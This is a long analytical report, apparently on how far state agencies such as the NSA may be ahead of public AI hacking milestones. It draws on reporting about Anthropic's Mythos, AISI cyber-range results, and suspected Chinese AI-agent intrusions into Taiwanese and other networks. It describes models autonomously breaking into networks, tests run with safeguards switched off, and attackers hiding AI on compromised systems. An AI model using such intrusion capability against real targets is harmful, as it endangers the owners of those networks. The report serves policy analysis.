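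The agency also has trouble keeping its own specialists. That month it invited potentially hundreds of former members of Tailored Access Operations, its elite hacking unit, to a reunion, hoping some would come back (Matishak, *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*, 2026). In September it began a reorganisation that gives AI its own "mission center" (Matishak, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, 2026). Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, said the change was probably needed, but warned that its success would depend on execution and on a workforce under mounting retirement pressure (Otto, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, 2026).

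Small teams made many of the old discoveries. Three people at GCHQ invented most of public-key encryption, and a small group at IBM found differential cryptanalysis. A few people can still have an important idea about training AI, but turning it into a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Even AI companies run short of them. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that officials were worried about Anthropic's limited computing capacity when the White House blocked it from giving about 70 more companies access to one of its models.

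A rich government could afford the chips, since the American codebreaking programme was already spending $11 billion a year in 2013. But most of the known spending on AI hacking has not gone to chips. US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, received dedicated AI funding for the first time in 2026. It is using the money to test commercial models and build infrastructure for switching between them, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

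Secrecy used to take little effort. IBM, for example, protected its design rules with numbered documents and locked safes. A government that trained a frontier model in secret would have to hide chip purchases, construction, a large electricity supply and the work of many engineers. That is harder but not impossible, because the government could put the computers inside a data centre with an innocent official purpose or spread them over several sites. The NSA's reported use of commercial models makes a hidden cluster seem less necessary, but doesn't rule one out.

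Codebreaking research also had almost no commercial market in the 1970s. AI companies now sell models that write and check software, and they publish test results to attract customers. That market gives outsiders a strong reason to develop the abilities an agency wants.

A company can still keep its best model to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For a time, only the company and its chosen partners could use it. Unlike IBM, which had a similar lead with the secret behind DES and kept quiet about it, Anthropic announced what its model could do.

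CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared the capabilities of AI to "digital nuclear weapons". The main problem with the comparison is that only states had nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, whereas private companies are building AI, according to a New York Times article republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

### Company models inside the NSA

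Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 2026 (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations and named only 12, and one source said the NSA was among those it had not named. Axios could not find out what the agency was doing with the model, but most organisations with access were using it to search their own systems for flaws. *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, did not have the model.

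The NSA had the model even though its parent, the Defense Department, was trying to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department had declared the company a "supply chain risk". A department with an equally good model of its own could have enforced the ban without losing much capability, but the NSA received an exemption.

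In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* says that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to guide its use of Mythos and customise models. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran in its headline, but the article says only that the model could be used to break into networks there.

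The New York Times gave a more cautious account in August. Officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test American military defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This confirms an interest in offensive use, but nobody has publicly identified a foreign network that the agency entered using the model.

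The NSA then lost some of its access to Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that the company disabled both for every customer to make sure it complied. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under older agreements. The government lifted the order about two weeks later. The NSA did not risk losing EternalBlue this way, because no supplier could switch it off.

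By August, Kosiba was saying, "We want access to all the models." Defense One noted that access can take several forms. The agency might use a model through a service the company controls, or run a copy inside a government system. Running its own copy would keep the agency's work much more secret, because a company can monitor activity on its own service.

The known dates do not suggest that the government routinely gets models long before everyone else.

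| Model | How the US government got it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Restricted access for selected organisations | Before any general release |
| A version of Google's Gemini | Defense Department integration | Within four days after commercial release |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Approved service for federal customers | August 2026, after public release in July |

Government users got access to Gemini and GPT-5.6 slightly later than ordinary customers, at least under the arrangements that officials and reporters have described. An intelligence agency may have had private access earlier.

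### What Mythos found in classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on 11 June that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

Officials later described something more limited. One told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before real intruders do. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* quoted an unnamed official, who said that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time.

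Finding a flaw does not always let someone break in, because the flaw may be minor or another defence may stop anyone from using it. The Associated Press did not report how many systems the testers examined, how serious the flaws were or what access the model had at the start. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that nobody has claimed an outside intrusion, and that Warner mentioned the test to argue for mandatory evaluation of models before release.

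Even the limited version is evidence that the NSA did not already have a secret equivalent. The agency also has to protect such systems, so if it had owned an equally good tool, it would have had every reason to use it on them first, and Mythos should then have found much less.

Other reports suggest that the model was faster than officials expected. According to a summary by Claw Times, Bloomberg reported in April that the NSA was comparing Mythos with its internal tools and that officials were "impressed by its speed and efficiency". The New York Times found that American defence and intelligence agencies had already spent billions on AI, but that little of this work had anticipated Mythos. One recently departed senior official told the newspaper that giving up the model would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

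There are other explanations. The owners of a classified system may leave known flaws unrepaired, and two equally good tools can find different flaws. An offensive unit could also have kept its best tool from the agency's own testers. The official who spoke of disarmament was defending access to Mythos and had a reason to exaggerate. More than 100 security experts and executives also wanted the June restrictions lifted, but they described the Mythos models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

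Many of that letter's signatories said they used other companies' models and open-source ones, which makes Mythos look less important without making a secret government model more likely. The evidence makes it unlikely that the NSA had a secret equivalent in wide use in spring 2026, but it does much less to rule out a tool known only to a small unit.

### How a state could still get ahead

If an agency and a bank receive the same model on the same day, the agency can do more with it. The bank can use it to search its own software for flaws. The agency can also give it unpublished flaws, working exploits, maps of foreign networks and access through implants already in place. No commercial customer can legally collect most of these.

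An invented example shows how much these additions could matter. Suppose an intrusion has three steps and a model working alone has a 50% chance of completing each one, so it completes all three about 13% of the time. If the agency adds a secret exploit that makes the first step certain and a stolen network map that raises the chance at the second to 90%, the same model's overall chance rises to 45%, more than three times as high.

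Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes a similar argument from tests of 18 American and Chinese models. It concludes that assessing a model alone understates the danger, because a harness, the software that connects a model to tools and memory and lets it act, can greatly increase what it achieves. Booz Allen is a defence contractor with a commercial interest in government demand for such systems, but the general point is sound, since a model that can only answer questions cannot carry out an intrusion.

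An agency could also train a company's model further on classified records of its own operations. The Financial Times reported that engineers were customising models at the NSA, which could mean anything from further training to writing instructions and connecting tools. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, described what would happen "if we train a model to go hack an entire country". He was explaining how the command would protect hospitals and schools, so the remark shows only that the command has considered such training.

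It is uncertain how much classified training data would help. BUSBY, the group in RAND's study of zero-days, supplied data on only 207 exploits from 14 years of work, and even a much larger state archive would be tiny beside the public code that companies use for training. But detailed records of real intrusions, including failed ones, are rare outside governments. A model trained on them could learn how to avoid notice and recover from mistakes, which it could hardly learn from published code.

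Early access could give an agency a better model than the public has. A presidential order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If the partners get a model 30 days after the government, and the public gets it two months later, the government will be three months ahead of the public. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected an earlier draft that proposed 90 days, partly because he feared slowing American companies.

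Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have each agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. These agreements don't show that the NSA can use the models in operations. Kosiba did not say which companies were working with the NSA or whether any had given it an unreleased model.

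The government may also learn more than the public about models that anyone can buy. The June order directs the NSA to maintain a classified process for measuring these models' hacking abilities, and developers may never see the results. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) mentions reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. If outsiders do not run equally demanding tests, a state could know what a public model can do before anyone else does.

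Other governments may control their companies more closely. A state could order a laboratory to hand over an unreleased model and keep quiet about it, which the American government has not done openly. In October the NSA (2026) and the FBI described how Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with government links, had helped state-linked hackers enter networks in several countries. This is good evidence of close cooperation in hacking, but the company is not known for building frontier models. American experts told the New York Times that Chinese developers were perhaps six months behind. A secret Chinese model would have to close that gap before it was ahead of the models American companies had released.

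A state could get ahead faster by stealing the weights of an AI company's unreleased model, which it could then run on its own machines without the company's monitoring. It would immediately have the same model as the company and would stay ahead of the public until a comparable one was released, which could take months. This is the easiest way for a state without a leading AI industry to gain a lead over the public.

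Imitation can help an AI developer catch up, but it is less useful for getting ahead. In September, the NSA (2026) warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models, which means training their own models on the answers of better ones. A developer can only distill a model it can query, so it can't distill one that a company has kept to itself.

### What suspected Chinese operations have used

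The known operations by suspected Chinese state hackers relied on commercial or public AI. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to spy on about 30 targets, a case it described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reported that the company attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude had automated 80–90% of the campaign, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

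An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 involved even less human direction. The Israeli security company Dream found that a team of AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks, worked for four days. The agents extracted scores of passwords, stole personnel records from the justice ministry and searched the nuclear safety agency for flaws, according to Reuters. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that eight agents mapped 21 government systems and changed tactics when they got stuck. The attackers built the whole tool from publicly available agents.

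China's role in that attack is likely but unproven. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents and said it had determined the source, but did not name it. The ministry also said the affected agencies had successfully "handled" the attacks, Blanchard and Satter reported in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). This account is hard to compare with Dream's findings because the company refused to share its data with reporters.

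Another campaign that came to light that month combined Anthropic's Claude Code with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes evidence, such as Chinese text in the code and servers in Hong Kong, which suggests that the attackers were based in China but not that they worked for the state.

A state with a much better secret model would have had less reason to use these public AI tools. But investigators are also more likely to discover operations that use them. Anthropic could see the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service, and Dream had recovered the agents' complete workspace. A state running its own model on its own computers would not be visible to an outside provider, and it could reduce the risk of investigators recovering its workspace. It might also save that model for better-defended targets.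 These cases are therefore good evidence that public AI is already useful to spies, but they only weakly suggest that states have nothing better.

Some groups are already running AI where AI companies cannot see it. According to a short AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese Hackers Use AI to Automate and Conceal Cyberattacks* (2026), Google has reported that Chinese state-linked hackers ran AI models on the networks they had broken into, which helped them avoid detection. AI can also make it harder to connect one operation with another. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware, including seven families of remote-control tools. Kaspersky found Fanny by searching for code that the Equation Group had reused, and this method will work less well if attackers can easily write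 new code for each target.

### The model, the system and its use

The estimates in the table are judgements for a leading American agency in 2026. They are not calculated from a sample, because no state AI system yet has a full set of dates.

| Where the state might be ahead | Closest historical figure | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The model | None that applies | 0 to 6 months |
| What the whole system can do | 3 to 8 years for tools | 6 months to 2 years |
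| Secret flaws used by the system | 1.5 to 9.5 years, before AI-assisted searching | Shorter, by an unknown amount |
| Hidden use against real targets | Median exposure delay of 5 years | Weeks to many years |

The general five-year estimate for a secret capability should not apply to Mythos Preview. An NSA five years ahead would have had something like it in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and would have been negotiating in 2026 for access to a model weaker than its own. A lead of zero to six months fits the known arrangements better, because it allows for early testing and for models that companies hold back. Proof that a state had secretly trained a frontier model, or had stolen one long before its release, would justify a higher figure.

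A system built around a model is more like the tools that agencies developed in the past, and outsiders may take years to work out its design. But they can match what it does without using the same design. Suppose an agency finishes a system in June 2026, and by June 2027 a better public model with ordinary tools can do the same work. The agency's lead in ability would then be one year, even if the design stayed secret until 2036.

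The range for tools is too long for AI systems because each new commercial release makes an AI system easier to match, which was not true of a hard-drive implant from 2008. Semafor reports that the best open models, which anyone can download, are less than a year behind the frontier. The upper estimate of two years allows for classified data and specialised tools that a better public model would not immediately make up for.

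An agency can renew this lead by putting each new model into its existing system. Cyber Command is building its infrastructure so that operators can switch between models from any supplier, and Novotny said these could include open models made in China. An agency that does this could stay a year ahead for a long time, although each version of its system would be ahead only briefly.

The secret flaws that such a system exploits each have their own lead over public knowledge. Public AI tools may shorten those leads by finding the flaws sooner. An AI system built around a few valuable zero-days could therefore lose much of its capability in one round of patches, as Coruna did when it had no browser exploit for newer iPhones.

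The state's advantage in use is the hardest to measure in years, because outsiders cannot legally carry out many of the same operations. The NSA already holds huge amounts of intercepted communications. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, expects AI to help analysts evaluate scattered information that now takes days or weeks to work through. A company with a better model could not do the same work without the intercepts.

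Agencies may also be slower than other attackers to let AI act alone. Novotny said that Cyber Command would never release a tool without a human involved, and Kosiba said that people would always have to check that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law. The hackers who attacked Taiwan apparently accepted much less supervision. In fully autonomous hacking, the most capable agency may therefore be behind a less careful group that uses public tools.

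The delay before outsiders discover an operation could become shorter or longer. Outsiders learned of the attack on Taiwan about six weeks after it began, and Axios reported the NSA's use of Mythos in the same month that Anthropic announced the model. The Equation Group stayed hidden for about 14 years. But Axios revealed only that the agency had the model, not what it had done with it. For operations that an agency runs on its own computers against a few carefully chosen targets, the historical median of five years is still a better guide than the two recent cases.

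## Correcting the date of an AI milestone

A public milestone is a published result showing that AI can do a given hacking task. The company that built the model usually has the capability before publication, and a state may get it before or after. Milestone lateness is the time from when a state can first use the capability to when the milestone is published. It is negative if publication comes first.

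### The calculation

The calculation starts with an exact statement of what the AI did, which should cover the task, the target's defences, the attacker's starting access, the computing budget and the success rate, because changing any of these can change the date. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that models solve harder tasks when testers raise the usual cap on computing.

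The date of the milestone is the date of the earliest publication that meets that description. The lateness is then:

milestone lateness = publication delay − time to obtain and adapt + own secret lead

The publication delay runs from the day the capability exists in a lab to the day of the milestone. The time to obtain and adapt runs from that first day until the state can use the capability itself. The state's own secret lead is how many months its own work brings that day of use forward. This lead is negative for a state that builds its own model and trails the lab.

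Suppose a lab has a capability in January and publishes it in June. A state that needs two months to obtain and adapt the model can use it in March, so the June date is three months too late. A state that needs eight months can't use it until September, so the June date is three months too early.

### Two test networks

AISI's results provide two milestones. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks that test whether a model can break in without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, with a route deliberately included for the attacker to find. It takes 32 steps to finish, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

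No model had finished AISI's 32-step range before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. If the capability is defined as succeeding at least half the time, the milestone dates from that later result.

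The harder range, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, followed many standard defensive practices and did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the result on 1 December.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | April 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
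| Successful runs | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Automated defences | None | Yes, including protection on individual computers |
| People or AI responding to the attack | None | None |
| Starting access | A foothold on the network | No login details, but more access to internal systems than AISI intended |

The models were given only a goal, administrative control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

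Those conditions limit what the result shows about real targets. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. No defenders were monitoring the network, so the test could not show whether a model can avoid detection or keep its access once defenders respond. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI treats this as "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker already has a foothold, and plans to test the two starting points separately.

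*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further differences. AISI had turned off a Windows protection for login details because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had no patches from September 2026 or later. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

Some of the differences made the test harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network has fewer ways in, and that the models had no internet access. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve them.

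Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly through basic means such as exposed passwords, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Models can therefore reach real targets with poor security, but these incidents are little evidence of whether they can reach well-defended ones.

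### How long the lab had the capability

The December milestone makes the better worked example because more of its dates are public. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November, before OpenAI released the model, and finished three days later. The report came out 18 days after the tests ended.

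Eighteen days understates the publication delay, however, because the older GPT-6 Astra could already do the task. AISI published a different test of that model on 28 September, 64 days before the December report, so OpenAI had the capability at least two months before the milestone. It may have had it for longer, because the Zero Energy range took five months to build and GPT-6 Astra beat it the first time AISI used it. An earlier model might have beaten it too if the range had existed then.

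GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed the task, which gives a rough upper limit on the delay. If OpenAI had no model capable of the task at the start of July, the delay was at most five months. However, the company may already have had a better unreleased model, and AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A reasonable range is two to five months, with three as the central guess.

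The end date is also open to argument. On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can qualify is by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Using that rating would make the milestone two weeks earlier. AISI's report is a better milestone because it gives the conditions and the number of runs. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for that model, but this did not demonstrate that the model had the required ability.

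### Lateness for different kinds of state

A state with early access gets the model from the company, as the NSA has done with Anthropic's. We assume the state needs one to three months to obtain and adapt the model, which includes preparing a version without safeguards, installing it on secure systems and connecting it to the agency's tools. Access itself can be quick, since AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra a week before OpenAI published its rating.

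Such a state may also get more out of an older model than the public does, for example by spending more on computing. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reran, with a larger budget, the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The length of task the model could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human expert work. At the growth rate in the same study, that gain equals about ten months of progress. AISI had already allowed large budgets, with a median of 73 million tokens (pieces of text) for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a state would have less to gain on Zero Energy. This report assumes that the state's own secret lead is between zero and six months.

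A state may instead rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, measures how far these trail closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that finding to 16 October 2026 and gives a lag of only four months for general AI ability, measured in May.

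AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a wider range. The earlier GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from four months before on short hacking tasks, but only one from nearly seven months before on the test networks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, the American testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released in February.

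These lags are measured between model releases, so they exclude the time before the closed model's release and the time a state needs to adapt the open one. If those two periods total one to four months, a lag of four to seven months becomes five to eleven. This range also assumes that the state has no secret lead of its own.

A state could also steal the weights of a company's model. No public case shows how long this would take, so the estimate assumes that the state has a working copy one to four months after the company does.

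For a state that builds its own model, the time to obtain is zero, so the correction depends only on how its developers compare with the lab's. The assumed range runs from seven months behind, like the best open-weight developers, to six months ahead. The central guess is four months behind because most states have far less computing power than the leading American companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

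All figures in the table are months, with the central guess in brackets.

| How the state gets the capability | Publication delay | Time to obtain and adapt | Own secret lead | Milestone lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to a lab's model | 2 to 5 (3) | 1 to 3 (2) | 0 to 6 (2) | −1 to 10 (3) |
| Open-weight models | 2 to 5 (3) | 5 to 11 (8) | 0 | −9 to 0 (−5) |
| Theft of a lab's model | 2 to 5 (3) | 1 to 4 (2) | 0 | −2 to 4 (1) |
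| A model of its own | 2 to 5 (3) | 0 | −7 to 6 (−4) | −5 to 11 (−1) |

The central guesses are that a state with early access could have beaten a network like Zero Energy from about September 2026, and a state relying on open-weight models could do so from about May 2027. The ends of each range are unlikely because every input would have to take its extreme value at once. For example, if the milestone's date were ten months late for a state with early access, an agency could have done in February what GPT-5.6 Sol could not do in July.

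The early-access result is lower than the earlier estimate of six months to two years for a leading agency's whole system. The agency can use stockpiled flaws and stolen network maps against real targets, but maps of real networks are useless on one that AISI invented.

The April milestone can be used to check the negative result for open-weight models. GLM-5.2 did not finish The Last Ones in AISI's tests, so a state relying on such models was still behind the public milestone in June. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's ability to build complete exploits to that of Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 can also finish The Last Ones, the lateness for such a state was about minus four months, not counting any time for adaptation. With Epoch AI's lag, it would be minus six or seven months.

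Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in warning about a rival's poorly safeguarded model. A model with comparable skill at building exploits may still be unable to complete a 32-step attack. AISI cautions that the lags it measured do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden jump closed models made in April.

### What a lead of five or sixteen years would have required

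A simpler method would be to subtract a historical lead from the date of the milestone. The general estimate of the lead for a secret capability was five years, which would put a secret equivalent of Mythos Preview in April 2021. The minimum lead in differential cryptanalysis was sixteen years, which would put the equivalent in April 2010.

A state model that could finish a 20-hour attack in April 2021 would have been far ahead of public models. In the time-horizon study, the best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about 3.2 hours, a length that had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019. At that rate, the length would have been about three minutes 58 months earlier, in April 2021, when the best-known public language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. A 20-hour attack is about 380 times as long. The comparison is loose because a test network requires more planning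 than a single task.

The chips are a firmer obstacle. Suppose training such a model takes 10^27 arithmetic operations, a round figure for a 2026 frontier model, and the chips run for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed.

| | April 2021 | April 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Good chip on sale | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia GTX 480, made for games |
| Chips needed | About 1 million | About 240 million |
| Power for the chips alone | 0.4 gigawatts | 60 gigawatts |

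At roughly $10,000 each, a million A100s would have cost $10 billion. Nvidia's entire data-centre business had sales of $6.7 billion in the year to January 2021. A rich state could have found the money but could hardly have bought so many chips unnoticed. The power needed in 2010 would have exceeded Britain's average electricity demand.

Training methods have also improved since 2021, so a team working then would have needed more chips than this or had to invent the improvements itself. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, and few other people had trained a model of that size. A secret project would have had to hire many such specialists without their colleagues noticing, or train its own. Researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until 2017, so in 2010 there was nobody to hire.

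A sixteen-year lead was therefore impossible in practice, and a five-year lead would have required a hidden industrial programme. The milestone marks when a machine could first break into such networks alone. Agencies could have done so in 2010 with skilled people and no AI. AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes 20 hours of human work.

### Why a lead of months can matter more than one of years

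The secret behind the DES tables gave the NSA little extra power over DES as the years passed, because the attack stayed impractical. But AI hacking ability grows so fast that a lead of a few months can mean a much stronger attacker.

One measure of the growth is the time it takes for the length of tasks that models can complete to double. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimates of this doubling time, which halved between November 2025 and February 2026. If we measure a lead by the growth during it, these estimates give the following values.

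| Estimate | Doubling time | Gain from a 6-month lead | Gain from a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon study, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Time-horizon study, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |

AISI's February figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time within a fixed computing budget, while the study's figures are for tasks they complete half the time. Doubling the length of a task also does not double its value to a spy. Progress can come in jumps that a smooth rate does not show. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy every time, but GPT-6 Astra, which existed by late September, succeeded in every completed run. On that task, a state one model ahead of another had a nearly reliable attacker when the other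 had none that worked.

Other tests show a smaller change between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that require a model to find new flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category, called Elite. The value of a lead therefore depends on whether the stronger model can successfully attack the target and the weaker one can't.

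Low running costs add to the advantage of having a model early. RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for a standard operation by a leading state group, which would pay for about 60,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. If a state had such a model three months before its rivals, it could try many more targets than its human operators could reach.

Even a lead of weeks can be useful, because software makers often publish a repair before it reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped for its Firefox browser. The model produced working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. If attackers can do this a few weeks before defenders expect them to, they can use many flaws while they are still open.

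A head start can help defenders as much as attackers. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations used restricted access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had comparable models. An agency that waits to use a short lead may find that others have already fixed the flaws it planned to exploit.

### Common errors

An exposure delay is the time from a tool's first use to its discovery, and treating it as a technical lead produces impossible dates. The Equation Group stayed hidden for about 14 years, but subtracting 14 years from April 2026 would put a secret Mythos Preview in 2012, five years before the transformer was introduced.

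An analyst can easily count the same delay twice, because many published figures already combine several delays. Suppose an agency could use GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. The December milestone is then about two months late. An analyst who adds another two months for "early access" gets four, which puts the agency's first use at the start of August, before the lab is known to have had the model. The analyst can avoid this error by writing down each delay's start and end dates and checking that no month is counted twice.

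A single figure for what "states" can do treats all states alike. The central guesses for Zero Energy run from minus five months to plus three, a spread of eight months in which task length would more than triple at AISI's February rate. A state can also move from one group to another when it loses access to a company's model or finds a new way to get it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers have been using cheap open models or buying access from illegal resellers. An attacker who buys access does not have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, though the company's safeguards may still apply.

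A capability can exist before anyone sees it in use. On 22 September, Martin reported that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software repairs. At the start of November, experts still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements are about different things, since AI-assisted attacks can increase without a large change in the total. But anyone who took the earlier ones to mean that attackers were not using AI would have been wrong.

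Silence is equally weak evidence that a state does have a secret capability. It is informative only if someone has looked where the capability would have left a trace, as happened when Mythos was tested on classified American systems.
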